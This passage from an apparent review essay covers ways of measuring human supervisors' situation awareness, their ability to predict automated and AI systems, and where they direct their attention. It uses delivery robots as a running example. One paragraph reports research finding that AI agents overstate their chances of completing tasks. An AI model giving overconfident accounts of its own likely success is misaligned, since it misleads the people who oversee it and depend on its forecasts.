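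The critics did not recalculate sensitivity, but they say it rests on the same rule, which counts a study as a success if any of its results was significant. This could favour SAGAT, because SAGAT studies usually have more scores to test than SPAM studies and so more chances of a false positive. A study that tests ten SAGAT questions separately has about a 40% chance of finding a difference on at least one of them even if there is none, assuming independent tests with a 5% false-positive rate. The gap between 94% and 64% may be real, but it is probably smaller than it looks.

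Moens and colleagues' 2026 review of 14 systematic reviews, covering more than 477 separate studies and 38 measurement tools, recommended SAGAT as the current best practice. But they acknowledge that all the evidence they present for its validity comes from Endsley's own reviews, so their recommendation isn't really independent. They found little evidence on reliability. In one study of nursing students, Cronbach's alpha, a measure of how closely answers to different questions correlate, ranged from 0.37 to 0.72. Researchers usually look for at least 0.7, but a low figure is less worrying here than in a personality test, because an operator can know where robot 4 is without knowing what the van hides.

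*Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026), a separate meta-analysis in the journal *Ergonomics*, combined 265 effect sizes from 87 studies published between 2000 and 2024 and found a moderate positive association between awareness and task performance. This result fits the lower estimate by Bakdash and colleagues better than Endsley's. Of the seven possible influences on awareness that the meta-analysis examined, the type of task had the strongest association with it, so results from air traffic control may not apply to delivery robots.

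The choice of questions can matter as much as the choice of technique. After each scenario, Durso and colleagues had an expert count the remaining control actions, as a measure of how efficiently the controller had moved the traffic. Controllers who answered more SAGAT questions about the future correctly left fewer actions undone, while those who did better on questions about the present left more. The four controllers who did well only on the present left an average of 24 actions, and the two who did well only on the future left 8. Two people are too few to establish anything, but the result makes sense if attending closely to the present leaves less time for planning. A researcher who asked mostly about the present might then rank the controllers in the wrong order.

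### What the questions do to the task

In Endsley's review, none of the 11 studies that tested whether SAGAT harmed performance or raised workload found that it did, while 6 of 15 found that SPAM did. The SAGAT results make it unlikely that freezing the task usually does serious harm, but they don't rule out a modest effect, which small studies often miss. Bakdash and colleagues criticise the review for treating a non-significant result as no effect.

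Unchanged performance also doesn't mean that awareness is unchanged. Sarter and Woods, two early critics of the method, argued that the questions act as cues, influencing what people recall and what they consider relevant. An operator asked at one freeze to name the robots with a blocked view may start checking for blocked views. If awareness and performance are only weakly related, her awareness could improve a good deal without a visible change in her performance. The interruption could also hurt her performance as much as the cue helps it.

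The evidence against live probes is more direct. In a master's thesis at Arizona State University, Zhang (2016) found that air traffic control students performed worse just after a SPAM question than just before it or during the same period in runs without questions, even though they had first been asked whether they were ready.

*Reactivity Effects of Situational Awareness SPAM Questionnaires on Enroute ATC* (2026) reports an experiment in which 50 psychology students learned to use an air traffic simulator and then ran a 16-minute scenario. Four groups got a call every two minutes with three yes-or-no questions. One group was asked only about perception, one only about comprehension, one only about projection, and one about a mixture of the three. A fifth group, which got no calls, had the fewest conflicts (cases where two aircraft came too close together). The projection group took the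 longest to answer and had the most conflicts.

Everyone then ran a second scenario with mixed questions, and the groups no longer differed significantly in conflicts. The projection group still took longer to answer than the comprehension and mixed groups, perhaps because it had formed a habit of checking. Otherwise the earlier questions had little lasting effect. The researchers conclude that the interference is small enough to keep using SPAM, and cite earlier experiments that found no interference with performance. Their participants were beginners who could predict when the phone would ring, so experienced operators might cope better or react differently. Still, the results suggest using SPAM to compare two displays under the same questions rather than to estimate how well people supervise without interruptions.

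### Signals from the body

Physiological measures let the operator keep working. Researchers have used eye tracking (which mainly shows where people direct their attention), heart rate and brain activity. These measures can indicate awareness only if they vary with a more direct measure of it.

Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Physiological Measurements of Situation Awareness*, reviewed 25 articles that had recorded both physiological measures and situation awareness. Eye movements under conscious control, such as how often and how long people looked at something, correlated with awareness in some studies, but blinking and pupil size did not. In their own review, Moens and colleagues counted ten of the studies as using SAGAT or a variant, and four of those found a significant correlation with at least one eye-movement measure. Because an eye tracker produces many measures, some of these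 four results may be due to chance. Results for heart measures were mixed. All three studies of electroencephalography (EEG), which records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp, found a positive relationship with probe scores, but this is a small number of studies.

*Physiological measurement of situation awareness* (Festa, Kim and colleagues, including Endsley, 2025) reports the most relevant recent experiment. Participants worked on several computer tasks at once at three levels of difficulty, and in a fourth condition they only monitored automation. The researchers stopped the simulation to collect SAGAT scores. In the 29 people with EEG recordings, an index of engagement predicted those scores even after controlling for workload, difficulty and performance. Measurements of blood oxygen in the brain, taken with near-infrared light, did not correlate with awareness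 in 24 people.

People scored about half as high on the SAGAT questions when they only monitored the automation as when they did the tasks themselves. For supervision, this may be a more important finding than the EEG result, which was that the signals could distinguish active work from monitoring with 76% accuracy. But if each of the four conditions supplied the same number of cases, guessing "active" every time would be right 75% of the time, so 76% is impressive only if the researchers balanced the active and monitoring cases.

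Festa and colleagues go further than the evidence when they take the EEG result as a sign that the index can measure awareness directly. Engagement may help people become aware of things without being the same as awareness. An operator can be engaged with robot 2 while robot 4 rolls into the road, and her brain signals wouldn't show which robot she was thinking about.

### Observers, disguised questions and staged failures

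An expert can rate an operator's awareness by watching her work, without interrupting her. In a study of 14 people in infantry exercises, such ratings agreed with SAGAT scores. In medicine, where observer ratings are most common, Moens and colleagues found that ratings of situation awareness were often less reliable than ratings of other non-technical skills, probably because observers can't see awareness.

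In the air traffic experiment, a single expert rated the controllers fairly consistently across scenarios, with correlations of 0.33 to 0.81. Part of that consistency may have come from the expert's opinion of each person. The ratings also had little relation to how many control actions were left at the end, with correlations of −0.47 to 0.14.

Researchers can also disguise questions as part of the job. An actor playing the copilot can question a pilot, and someone posing as a colleague can phone a controller. (Durso and colleagues used the controllers' normal phone line but told them that some calls would be questions.) In our example, someone posing as a customer might call to ask whether her parcel will arrive in the next five minutes. The call would still make the operator look at a robot, but real customers call too, so such interruptions are a normal part of the job. The researcher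 can give every participant the same number of calls and vary only what the callers ask about.

A handover is another natural opportunity to find out what the operator has noticed. The colleague taking over the desk asks "Anything I should watch?", and the researcher notes whether the operator mentions the van. The question can't affect her supervision because she has already finished. But there is only one handover per shift, and if she doesn't mention the van, the researcher can't tell whether she missed it or thought it too obvious to mention.

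Staged failures test whether supervisors catch errors, which is closer to what matters. Durso and colleagues arranged for pilots to repeat instructions back wrongly or fail to follow them, and for an assistant to enter a wrong route into the computer. The controllers caught 50% of the errors alone and 54% with the assistant. Only four errors counted in each scenario, so an individual's score is very imprecise. A controller who catches half of all errors on average will score 25% or less in nearly a third of scenarios. Controllers who did well alone were no more likely to do well with the assistant (correlation −0.18).

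In the same experiment, none of SART, SAGAT and SPAM predicted how many errors a controller would catch when working alone. In the scenario with the assistant, controllers who had answered more SAGAT questions about the present tended to catch more errors, though with 12 people this could be chance (p < 0.08). So did those who had taken longer to answer the phone in the SPAM scenario. SPAM uses a slow answer as a sign of heavy workload, but these controllers may have sensibly been dealing with the aircraft before the phone. The relationships may be weak because the questions miss something about noticing errors, or because four errors are too few to measure how well controllers notice them.

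Staged failures can also be intrusive. An operator who has seen a robot roll into a road when it should have stopped will watch the next crossing more carefully. The experimenter can avoid this by staging a single failure at the end, but then gets only one yes-or-no result per person.

### Predicting who will crash

Tivesten, Victor and colleagues (2019), in *Out-of-the-loop crash prediction*, learned more from a single staged event by analysing what drivers had done before it. Their 54 drivers were a subset of those in the test-track experiments in *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (2018). Each had supervised a highly reliable car for 30 minutes when a stationary object appeared that the car would not avoid. Many crashed even though they were looking at the object and the researchers had told them about the system's limitations and their role as supervisors.

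Drivers were more likely to crash if they had earlier looked too little at the road ahead, kept their gaze concentrated on the centre of the road, or responded slowly when the car reminded them to pay attention. Because staring straight ahead was also a warning sign, checking only that the driver's eyes are on the road would not be enough. The Automation Expectation Mismatch algorithm combines measures of all three behaviours, and it was very good at separating the drivers who crashed from those who didn't.

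That result comes from drivers in the same experiments that Tivesten and colleagues used to develop the algorithm. With 54 people and many possible ways to measure each behaviour, some combination is likely to fit well partly by chance. A stronger test would fix the algorithm and its cut-offs in advance, then apply them to new drivers, in other cars and with other kinds of failure. The behaviour that precedes a crash into a stationary object on a test track may not precede a failure to notice, say, that the car is drifting out of its lane.

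The proportion of warnings that are correct also depends on how many drivers are at risk. Suppose the algorithm flags 90% of drivers who would crash and 10% of those who wouldn't. If 30 drivers in 100 would crash, it flags 27 of them and 7 of the others, so about four warnings in five are correct. If only 2 in 100 would crash, it flags about 2 of them and 10 of the others, so most warnings are wrong.

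Tivesten and colleagues, who all worked at Volvo Cars, suggest using the algorithm in vehicles with eye trackers to give drivers feedback, or even to switch the automation off when they aren't sufficiently engaged. That might well make driving safer, but it would change the behaviour the algorithm relies on, because drivers would learn which eye movements keep the system running. The algorithm also involves some interruption, since it uses response times to the car's reminders, which are in effect live probes.

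### Checking a quiet measure

Festa and colleagues had to stop the task and ask questions to find out whether a brain signal reflects awareness. They therefore found the relationship in people who were being questioned and may have been rehearsing positions and readings in case the task stopped. An employer could record the same signal during a normal shift, but couldn't confirm that it still reflected awareness without asking questions again.

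Salmon and colleagues assessed 17 techniques for use in military and emergency command, concluded that none was adequate, and recommended using several different kinds together. Combining measures helps most when they have different weaknesses, so it helps less if researchers chose all the others because they agree with SAGAT. Moens and colleagues say researchers often validate new tools by checking for that agreement.

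Control groups can at least show how much the questions change what operators do. In our example, one group of operators might answer questions about parked vehicles, a second might answer questions about batteries and parcels, and a third might get none. All three would meet the same van at the same point. If the second and third groups catch the problem equally often, the interruption itself does little harm. If the first group catches it more often than the others, the questions about vehicles alerted operators to the problem, and their scores overstate what people know in normal work.

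Researchers can also compare a person's behaviour in the minutes after a question with her behaviour in the same minutes of a run without questions, as Zhang did. Or they can freeze the task only once for each person, at a random moment, and end the session after the questions. The questions then can't affect later behaviour, though people who know that a freeze is coming may still prepare for it. Using one freeze goes against the usual advice to have at least two or three per scenario, and it takes many more people to get the same number of answers.

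Researchers could test a measure that doesn't interrupt supervisors, such as the EEG index, by recording it in both questioned and unquestioned groups and then staging one failure at the end. If the index predicts who catches the failure equally well in both groups, there is some reason to trust it when nobody is asking questions. Such studies need to be much larger than most in this field. Each group would need about 93 people for an 80% chance of detecting a difference between catching 50% and 70% of failures, with one failure per person. Durso and colleagues had 12 controllers in total, and the 2026 experiment on SPAM divided 50 students among five groups.

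## Measuring whether supervisors can predict the system

A supervisor who knows what a machine is about to do has time to stop it. The projection questions in a freeze probe partly test this knowledge, but "what will happen next?" can refer to several different things, and a supervisor may predict one well and another badly.

### Three things to predict

As robot 4 approaches the kerb, the operator could be predicting what the surroundings will do (a car will come down the hidden lane), what the system will do (robot 4 will roll off the kerb without waiting), or whether the system will fail (robot 4 will enter the lane when it isn't safe).

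These predictions draw on different knowledge. A new operator with twenty years of driving behind her might expect the car but assume that the robot will wait for it, as a careful person would. An engineer who wrote the software might know that the robot will go and never think of the car. To see this failure coming, an operator has to combine what each of them knows. (She might also predict it with no understanding at all, just because robots often get into trouble at that corner.)

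The difference between predicting a system's answer and knowing the correct one affects how researchers score answers. In *Keeping Parts Honest* (2026), participants picked a bird's species with the help of explanations of how an image-recognition model had classified it. The researchers compared each answer with both the true species and the model's choice. When the model is wrong, a single answer can't match both, so a participant who names the correct species is scored as failing to predict the model. It would be better to ask separately what species the bird is and what species the model chose.

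People seem able to separate what they expect an agent to do from what they think a human should do. *"Trust me on this" Explaining Agent Behavior to a Human Terminator* (2025), which is about helping an operator decide when to stop an agent and take control, reports that in a driving task, what people expected the agent to do differed significantly from their idea of the best way for a human to drive. That doesn't show that their expectations were accurate.

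Researchers also have to be clear about what counts as a failure. Robot 4's software is working as designed when it doesn't detect the car behind the van, so an operator reaching for the stop button could truthfully say that the robot won't malfunction. Hora de Carvalho (2024), in *Evaluating Front-end & Back-end of Human Automation Interaction Applications*, distinguishes breakdowns of hardware or software from cases where automation works as designed but not as the user expects. A safer question is about an event that anyone can check, such as whether the robot and a car will be in the lane at the same time.

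### Stopping the film before the hazard

The best-developed tests of prediction come from driver training. In a traditional hazard perception test, people watch films of traffic and press a button when they see a hazard, and faster responses earn higher scores. But drivers may respond slowly only because they didn't think the situation was dangerous enough to press the button. Lim, Sheppard and Crundall (2014) suggest in *A predictive hazard perception paradigm differentiates driving experience cross-culturally* that drivers used to dangerous roads may become desensitised to hazards, which would make them look less skilled than they are.

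Jackson, Chapman and Crundall (2009), in *What happens next?*, stopped each driving film just before the hazard developed and asked viewers what would happen next. The screen went black for some viewers and stayed on the final frame for others. Experienced British drivers predicted better than novices, and Lim and colleagues also found a difference by experience when they used the method to compare Malaysian and British drivers. In later British work, a prediction test distinguished experienced drivers from novices after several button-press tests had failed to. In a Spanish version, viewers also say what the hazard is and where it is, so researchers can tell whether a driver missed a cyclist, for example, or saw him but misjudged what he would do.

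Experience doesn't always improve prediction. In a study of closed-circuit television, also called *What happens next?*, 50 professional observers and 50 untrained people watched footage and rated the likelihood of a crime on a six-point scale. Both groups could distinguish the sequences that led to crimes from those that didn't, and the professionals did no better than the untrained people. However, most of the professionals were men, and a second experiment did not rule out that women do better at the task, so sex may have hidden an effect of experience.

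The television study included sequences in which nothing happened. If every sequence ended in a hazard, an operator who always expected trouble would get a perfect score, and operators would also know that a hazard was coming.

All these tests measure predictions about people and traffic. To adapt them for our operator, a researcher could stop the robots' video a few seconds before each crossing and ask her separately what the traffic will do, what the robot will do and whether she would step in. The video would have to stop early enough to leave her time to act, because predicting that robot 4 will roll out is of little use once it is already moving.

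### Predicting an AI model's answers

Researchers who study explanations of AI use a test called forward simulation. A person sees an input, such as a film review, and predicts what the model will output. In a related test, counterfactual simulation, the person sees an input and the model's output, then predicts the output for a changed version of the input.

Hase and Bansal's *Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020) set a pattern for later tests. If a model is right 90% of the time, someone who works out the right answer will predict the model's output 90% of the time while knowing nothing about its mistakes. For their forward test, Hase and Bansal therefore chose items so that the model was wrong on half of them, so this strategy would score only 50%. They also tested each person before and after showing explanations. Students completed 39 tests and made 2,166 predictions. Before seeing explanations,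 they correctly predicted whether the model would call a film review positive or negative about 63% of the time, and whether it would put a person's income above $50,000 about 71% of the time.

Explanations did little to improve the students' predictions. Of 20 comparisons (five kinds of explanation, grouped by type of data and again by type of test), two showed a significant improvement, and chance alone would produce about one. The students' ratings of an explanation did not predict whether it had helped them.

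In Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, 200 people predicted how a simulated AI would sort curves into two classes. The AI classified each curve by whether a certain stretch of it held a peak or a valley, and a heatmap showed people where to look. The researchers varied how much of the heatmap covered the right stretch. After 20 practice trials with feedback, people made 20 predictions without feedback, on which guessing would score 50%.

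| Overlap of heatmap with the right stretch | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% |
| 85% | 62.5% |
| 70% | 54.4% |
| 55% | 52.5% |

The average of 69% combines people who did very well with people who were close to guessing. With fully correct heatmaps, 23 of 51 people got at least 16 of the 20 right, which someone guessing would manage about once in 170 attempts. Only 12 of those 23 could describe the rule. Some of the other 11 may have understood it without being able to put it into words, but the result suggests that good prediction isn't proof of a good mental model. Asking people whether they understood was no more reliable. In the two groups with the worst heatmaps, about four in ten people said they understood how the AI worked, although these groups predicted barely better than chance.

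The simulated AI never made a mistake, so this experiment could not measure whether people can foresee errors. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, used a real model, GPT-4. Their 28 participants saw its answer to a yes-or-no question and predicted its answer to a related one, first without and then with the model's explanation of its original answer. With the explanation, accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, and average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5. Hong and Roth conclude that explanations help people predict the model. I put more weight on the confidence figures, because a two-point accuracy gain over about 700 predictions could well be due to chance.

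Supervising a robot or a software agent involves predicting a series of actions rather than one answer. In *Modeling Others' Minds as Code* (2025), people watched 20 steps of behaviour, some by humans and some by scripted agents, and predicted the next five actions. Researchers scoring a series of predictions have to decide whether to give credit for partly correct ones. Someone who gets each action right 80% of the time, independently, will get all five right only about 33% of the time.

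People often predict what an AI system will do from what they know about other people. *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025) describes earlier experiments in which participants saw how a person or a language model did on one task and guessed how it would do on another. Their guesses were good for people and poor for language models. They also tended to assume that tasks that are hard for people are hard for AI. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, collected 19,000 such generalisations across 79 tasks. They found that when the stakes are high, a more capable model can do worse than a weaker one on the tasks people choose to give it, because people trust it on tasks it does badly.

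*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) cites evidence that people were only slightly better than chance at predicting when GPT-4 would succeed, and that such predictions become less reliable as models improve. GPT-4 is now well behind the best models, so the exact figures are out of date, but this evidence gives no reason to think the problem has gone away.

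### Calibration and discrimination

A yes-or-no prediction doesn't show how sure the person was. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026) makes a useful distinction between whether an AI's strengths and weaknesses match what a user expects and how certain the user is about them. Asking for probabilities captures both. The usual way to score them is the Brier score, which comes from weather forecasting:

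Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (p − o)²

Here N is the number of forecasts, p is the stated probability of failure, and o is 1 if the system failed and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

Suppose the robots fail at 10 of 100 crossings, a far higher rate than in the earlier example, and Dana gives every crossing a 10% chance of failure. Her squared error is 0.1², or 0.01, for each of the 90 safe crossings and 0.9², or 0.81, for each of the 10 failures. Her Brier score is (90 × 0.01 + 10 × 0.81) / 100 = 0.09.

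Dana gives every crossing a 10% chance of failure, and 10% of them do fail, so she is perfectly calibrated. But because she gives a crossing with a parked van the same chance as one on an empty road, she can't use her forecasts to decide which robot to watch. She lacks discrimination, the ability to give higher probabilities of failure to the cases that fail.

Now suppose 20 of the crossings have a parked van, and 8 of the 10 failures happen there. Three colleagues make forecasts for the same crossings.

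| Operator | Forecast with a van | Forecast without a van | Brier score | Calibration error | Discrimination (AUC) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dana | 10% | 10% | 0.090 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Elena | 40% | 2.5% | 0.068 | 0 | 0.83 |
| Fay | 90% | 50% | 0.298 | 0.48 | 0.83 |
| Gus | 0% | 0% | 0.100 | 0.10 | 0.50 |

The last two columns use measures that *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda et al., 2024) applied to people's confidence in AI. Expected calibration error groups forecasts by stated probability, finds the gap between that probability and the actual failure rate in each group, and averages the gaps, weighted by group size. For Fay this is 0.2 × |0.9 − 0.4| + 0.8 × |0.5 − 0.025| = 0.48. AUC, the area under the curve, is the chance that a randomly chosen failure received a higher forecast than a randomly chosen safe crossing, with ties counting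 as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1.

Fay has by far the worst Brier score, yet she ranks the crossings in the same order as Elena and would be better than Dana at choosing which robot to watch. Her problem is also easier to fix, because someone could tell her how often the robots fail, whereas Dana needs to learn how a parked van affects the cameras. Gus, who thinks the robots never fail, scores almost as well as Dana. A researcher who reported only the Brier score would miss most of these differences.

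Steyvers and colleagues found that people had trouble with both calibration and discrimination. Participants read a language model's answer and explanation and estimated the chance that the answer was correct. On multiple-choice questions, they generally overestimated the models' accuracy. Across three experiments with about 40 people each, their discrimination, measured by AUC, was between 0.59 and 0.60, while the models' internal probabilities had an AUC of 0.75 to 0.78. Longer explanations made people more confident without improving their discrimination. When the researchers matched the wording of the explanations ("I am not sure", "I am sure") to the models' internal probabilities, both calibration and discrimination improved. Participants judged existing answers, which is easier in some ways than forecasting what a system will do.

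AI agents can overestimate their chances of success, so a supervisor who adopted their forecasts would be overconfident too. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) asked agents to estimate their chances of completing a task before, during and after the attempt. Some agents predicted a 77% chance of success but succeeded only 22% of the time. Estimates made beforehand tended to distinguish successes from failures better than reviews of the finished work, although the difference wasn't always significant. Asking the agents to look for bugs gave the best calibration.

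### Expecting no surprise

Predictions may also determine how much people watch. *Great expectations* (Engström, Bärgman and colleagues, 2017) applies predictive processing, a theory from neuroscience, to driving. In this theory, the brain constantly predicts sensory input and responds to differences between the predicted and actual input. Each prediction has a degree of certainty, called precision. People look around to find out more when they are uncertain, and look less when they are certain because they learn little from looking.

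Engström and colleagues suggest treating trust in automation as the precision of a person's predictions about it. After our operator has watched thousands of uneventful crossings, she expects the next one to go the same way and has less reason to check. Checking less can be a sensible use of her time, but she may miss something unusual when it happens.

They describe several ways expectations can go wrong. Some expectations become outdated. Finnish and Swedish drivers turning right had learned to look left for traffic, and after two-way cycle lanes became common, some hit cyclists coming from the right. In other cases, a person's expectations are accurate but she is unlucky, as our operator would be if a wheel fell off a robot halfway across. People can also be falsely certain when they are right about what usually happens but underestimate how often it doesn't. For example, a new driver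 might look down to send a text because the car ahead probably won't brake.

The opposite mistake, false uncertainty, can make people safer. When Sweden switched to driving on the right in 1967, crashes fell and took two years to return to their old level. Engström and colleagues attribute this to drivers being more careful because they were less sure what to expect.

The theory fits these cases well, but they were already known, and habit or caution would explain some of them without any theory of the brain. *Great expectations* reports no new experiment. A direct test would be to record operators' forecasts and eye movements in separate sessions and check whether those most certain about a crossing look at it least. Even then, forecasts might only loosely match eye movements, because the theory concerns predictions that people mostly don't put into words. A driver can tell a researcher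 that the car might fail and still not expect it to fail at that moment, which may partly explain why some drivers watch an obstacle and hit it.

### Forecasts made on request and surprise reported afterwards

Asking an operator what a robot will do may prompt her to form an expectation she didn't already have, and can also teach her something. In a thesis at Carnegie Mellon University, *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples*, Narayan (2025) taught people how two simulated robots behaved and tested whether they could predict the robots' routes in new settings. One robot delivered packages on a small grid, where it avoided mud and gained from passing through recharging stations, both shown as coloured shapes so that people couldn't rely on common sense. Seeing wrong demonstrations and explaining their predictions aloud helped people remember the robots' behaviour. The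 thesis doesn't show that asking for a forecast alone has the same effect, but a researcher who asks for forecasts and reasons throughout a shift is probably training the operator as well as testing her.

One remedy is to collect forecasts in a separate session after the supervision is over. This also avoids a scoring problem, because an operator who predicts a failure during supervision will usually prevent it, and her forecast then can't be checked. A simulator can show what would have happened if she hadn't intervened, as it does for projection questions, but on a real street nobody knows what robot 4 would have done.

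Asking people afterwards whether something surprised them doesn't disturb the task, but their answers are hard to interpret. The questionnaire in *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) described five types of failure in which an AI agent violates a user's expectations. It asked people who had experienced one what went wrong and how likely they were to delegate similar tasks again. This is a good way to learn how failures affect trust, but a poor way to learn what people expected, because they already know what happened and can't report failures they didn't notice. Surprise also does little to help the supervisor if it comes when robot 4 is already in the lane.

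### Test cases and rare failures

A prediction score depends heavily on the cases the researcher picks. In the experiment by Hong and Roth, accuracy without explanations was 82% when the follow-up question changed a word such as "all" to "some", and 36% when it changed an assumption behind the original question. Guessing would have done better than 36%. A researcher could get almost any average between those figures by changing the mix of questions. Hase and Bansal acknowledge that many of their altered film reviews used words in ways no real reviewer would. Drawing cases from the robots' logs would help, as would reporting scores separately for each type of crossing.

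But logs contain mostly routine behaviour. At the earlier rate of one misjudged crossing in 10,000, a random sample of 1,000 crossings has about a 90% chance of containing no failures. An operator could then predict every crossing correctly by always saying that the robot will cross safely. Gus, who gives every crossing a 0% chance of failure, would have an expected Brier score of 0.0001, which is nearly perfect but isn't evidence that he can predict failures.

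Researchers can measure discrimination by adding recorded or staged failures to the test, since AUC doesn't depend directly on how common failures are. But they can't use the same test to measure calibration on an ordinary shift, because people who see a failure every few minutes will forecast higher chances of failure. The added failures also have to resemble future ones.

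## Measuring where supervisors direct their attention

An operator may know that parked vans block the robots' view and expect robot 4 to roll out anyway, but still miss the fault because she is busy with robot 2. To study how supervisors divide their attention, researchers usually record where they look. An eye tracker follows the eyes with a camera and records fixations, short pauses when the gaze rests on one spot. Researchers divide the scene into areas of interest, such as one robot's video or the map, and work out which area each fixation falls in.

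Aviation accidents have prompted much of this work. Mumaw and Billman's *Limitations on the Use of Eye-Tracking Data to Understand Operator Awareness* describes an industry analysis of 18 accidents and incidents in which crews lost track of what their aircraft was doing. In all 18, the crew's attention had moved away from the flight path beforehand, sometimes because they had decided to do paperwork. The analysis doesn't show how dangerous it is to look away, because it left out flights on which crews looked away and nothing went wrong.

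### What an eye tracker can measure

The simplest measure is the share of dwell time, the percentage of the task that a person spends looking at each area. It reflects someone's overall priorities well and is easy to average across people, but it doesn't show when they looked. Suppose Hana and Ivan each spend 30 seconds out of two minutes looking at robot 4's video, a dwell share of 25%. Hana looks at it for two seconds in every eight, while Ivan watches it for 30 seconds straight and then ignores it for 90. Ivan could miss a fault entirely.

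The time since the last look, which Mumaw and Billman call neglect latency, would distinguish Hana, whose longest gap is six seconds, from Ivan, whose longest is 90. Researchers can compare these gaps with the time budget, which is eight seconds for robot 4. However, a long gap isn't always a mistake. Robot 2 can wait on its doorstep for minutes without anyone looking at it, and a pilot needs to check an instrument more often when its reading is changing quickly.

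Fixation length is harder to interpret. A few studies suggest that skilled pilots make shorter fixations because they take in information faster, which leaves them more time to think. But a short fixation could also be a hurried glance that took in very little. Paul Fitts and his colleagues recorded the eye movements of 40 pilots during landings and took long fixations as a sign that an instrument was hard to read, while some later researchers have taken them as a sign of deeper processing.

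Researchers can also check whether a person looks at the right place soon after a key event, for example whether a pilot looks at the autothrottle display after the autothrottle stops controlling airspeed. But the timing of the look may be a coincidence. If our operator checks robot 4 every ten seconds regardless of what happens, she will look at it within five seconds of the van's appearance about half the time. To allow for this, researchers can count how often she looks at robot 4 during the same five seconds in runs without a van.

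The scan sequence is the order in which the gaze moves between areas. Researchers often tabulate how frequently it moves from each area to each of the others. Frequent movements from the map to robot 4's video might suggest that the operator is checking one against the other, but they might only reflect the screen layout. Similarly, a very regular sequence could come from a disciplined operator or from one who is looking at each area without paying attention.

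### Looking without attending

All these measures record where people look, but people can look at something while thinking about something else. Mumaw and Billman cite a study by Casner and Schooler in which pilots' minds sometimes wandered during a monitoring task. The pilots had some control over this and could stay focused when they expected a short, important period of monitoring. Gaze is therefore probably a better guide to attention in busy periods than in quiet ones, where supervisors spend most of their time.

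Listening causes a similar problem, since a pilot may be looking at a display while working out a complicated radio instruction. Peripheral vision, by contrast, makes gaze data understate what people notice. A pilot can see out of the corner of her eye that the altitude reading is changing fast, and an eye tracker won't show what made her look at it. Eisma, Bakay and de Winter, in *Expectancy or Salience?*, tested how much people rely on peripheral vision. They had 33 people monitor a set of dials while a computer hid everything except a small window around the point of gaze. Without peripheral vision, participants no longer spread their attention effectively.

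People can also look directly at something and not see it, which psychologists call inattentional blindness. In the best-known demonstration, by Simons and Chabris, almost half of the viewers who were following one element of a video did not notice a person in a gorilla suit walking through it. Expectation can have the same effect in a cockpit, as when a visual check before the crash of Spanair flight 5022 missed that the flaps were in the wrong position for take-off. Someone who does notice a reading may still not understand it, like the pilots in a simulator study who looked at an inappropriate autopilot mode and left it on.

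A missing fixation is therefore usually stronger evidence about what someone knew than a fixation is. If our operator never looked at robot 4's video, she almost certainly didn't know about the van. If she did look, researchers still need to find out what she took in, so Mumaw and Billman recommend combining gaze data with verbal reports, knowledge tests and the person's actions.

### How often should a supervisor look?

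Even a perfect record of attention would not show whether an operator attended well. Spending 25% of the time on robot 4 might be too much or too little, depending on what all six robots were doing. Cabrall (2019) argues in *Human Factors of Monitoring Driving Automation* that vigilance is a property of the relationship between the driver and the scene, and that researchers should ask whether the driver is attentive enough for the demands of the moment. To answer that question, they need a normative baseline, a calculated standard of how an ideal supervisor would divide attention.

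John Senders proposed the first influential model of how often an observer should look at an instrument. He borrowed from communications engineering the theorem that reconstructing a wave from regular samples requires at least two samples per cycle. If an instrument's reading has a bandwidth of W, meaning that its fastest fluctuations have a frequency of W cycles per second, an ideal observer needs to look at it about 2W times a second. For example, a dial with a bandwidth of 0.05 Hz takes 20 seconds to complete its fastest cycle, so the observer needs to look at it 2 × 0.05 = 0.1 times a second, or once every ten seconds.

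*Visual Sampling Processes Revisited* (Eisma, Cabrall and de Winter, 2018) describes how Senders tested the rule. Five students watched four dials for an hour a day over 30 days and pressed a key whenever a pointer crossed a threshold. Their rate of looking at each dial closely followed the line 0.05 + 2.44W, which is a little steeper than the rule predicts. In later experiments, five high school students watched six dials, and the line was much flatter, at 0.18 + 0.61W. The table shows the times between looks that these lines imply.

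| Bandwidth of dial | Time between looks under Senders's rule | Time between looks on the line for six dials |
|---|---|---|
| 0.03 Hz | 16.7 s | 5.0 s |
| 0.05 Hz | 10.0 s | 4.8 s |
| 0.12 Hz | 4.2 s | 3.9 s |
| 0.20 Hz | 2.5 s | 3.3 s |
| 0.32 Hz | 1.6 s | 2.7 s |
| 0.48 Hz | 1.0 s | 2.1 s |

The students looked at the slow dials more often than they needed to and at the fast ones less often. Senders suggested that they kept forgetting where the slow pointers were. People may also read a pointer's speed as well as its position, which would halve the number of looks they need. But Eisma and colleagues point out that this can't explain why the four-dial and six-dial results differ. The bandwidths add up to 1.2 Hz in both cases, so the rule gives a total of 2.4 looks a second. Going by the fitted lines, people made about 3.1 looks a second with four dials and 1.8 with six.

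Eisma and colleagues were the first to properly repeat the six-dial experiment, using 86 people and a modern eye tracker. They got nearly the same line as Senders. The slope was 1.00 when the fast dials were in the middle of the screen but 0.44 when they were in the corners, because people were reluctant to move their eyes so far. An operator might therefore depart from the baseline because the screen is badly arranged.

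Senders could not record the pointers and people's eye movements together, so he couldn't tell whether people were looking at regular intervals or responding to what they saw. *On Senders's models of visual sampling behavior* sets out three models from his thesis: periodic sampling, constrained random sampling, and conditional sampling, in which the current reading affects when a person looks again. The data from Eisma and colleagues support conditional sampling. People were two to three times as likely to be looking at a dial when its pointer was at the threshold as when it was 45 degrees away.

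The experiment is less informative about whether people caught the crossings. Participants pressed the same key for every dial, and the researchers counted a crossing as caught if there was an unused key press within half a second of it. The average score was about 50%. There was roughly one crossing a second, so someone who pressed the key once a second without looking would score around 60% if the crossings came at random times.

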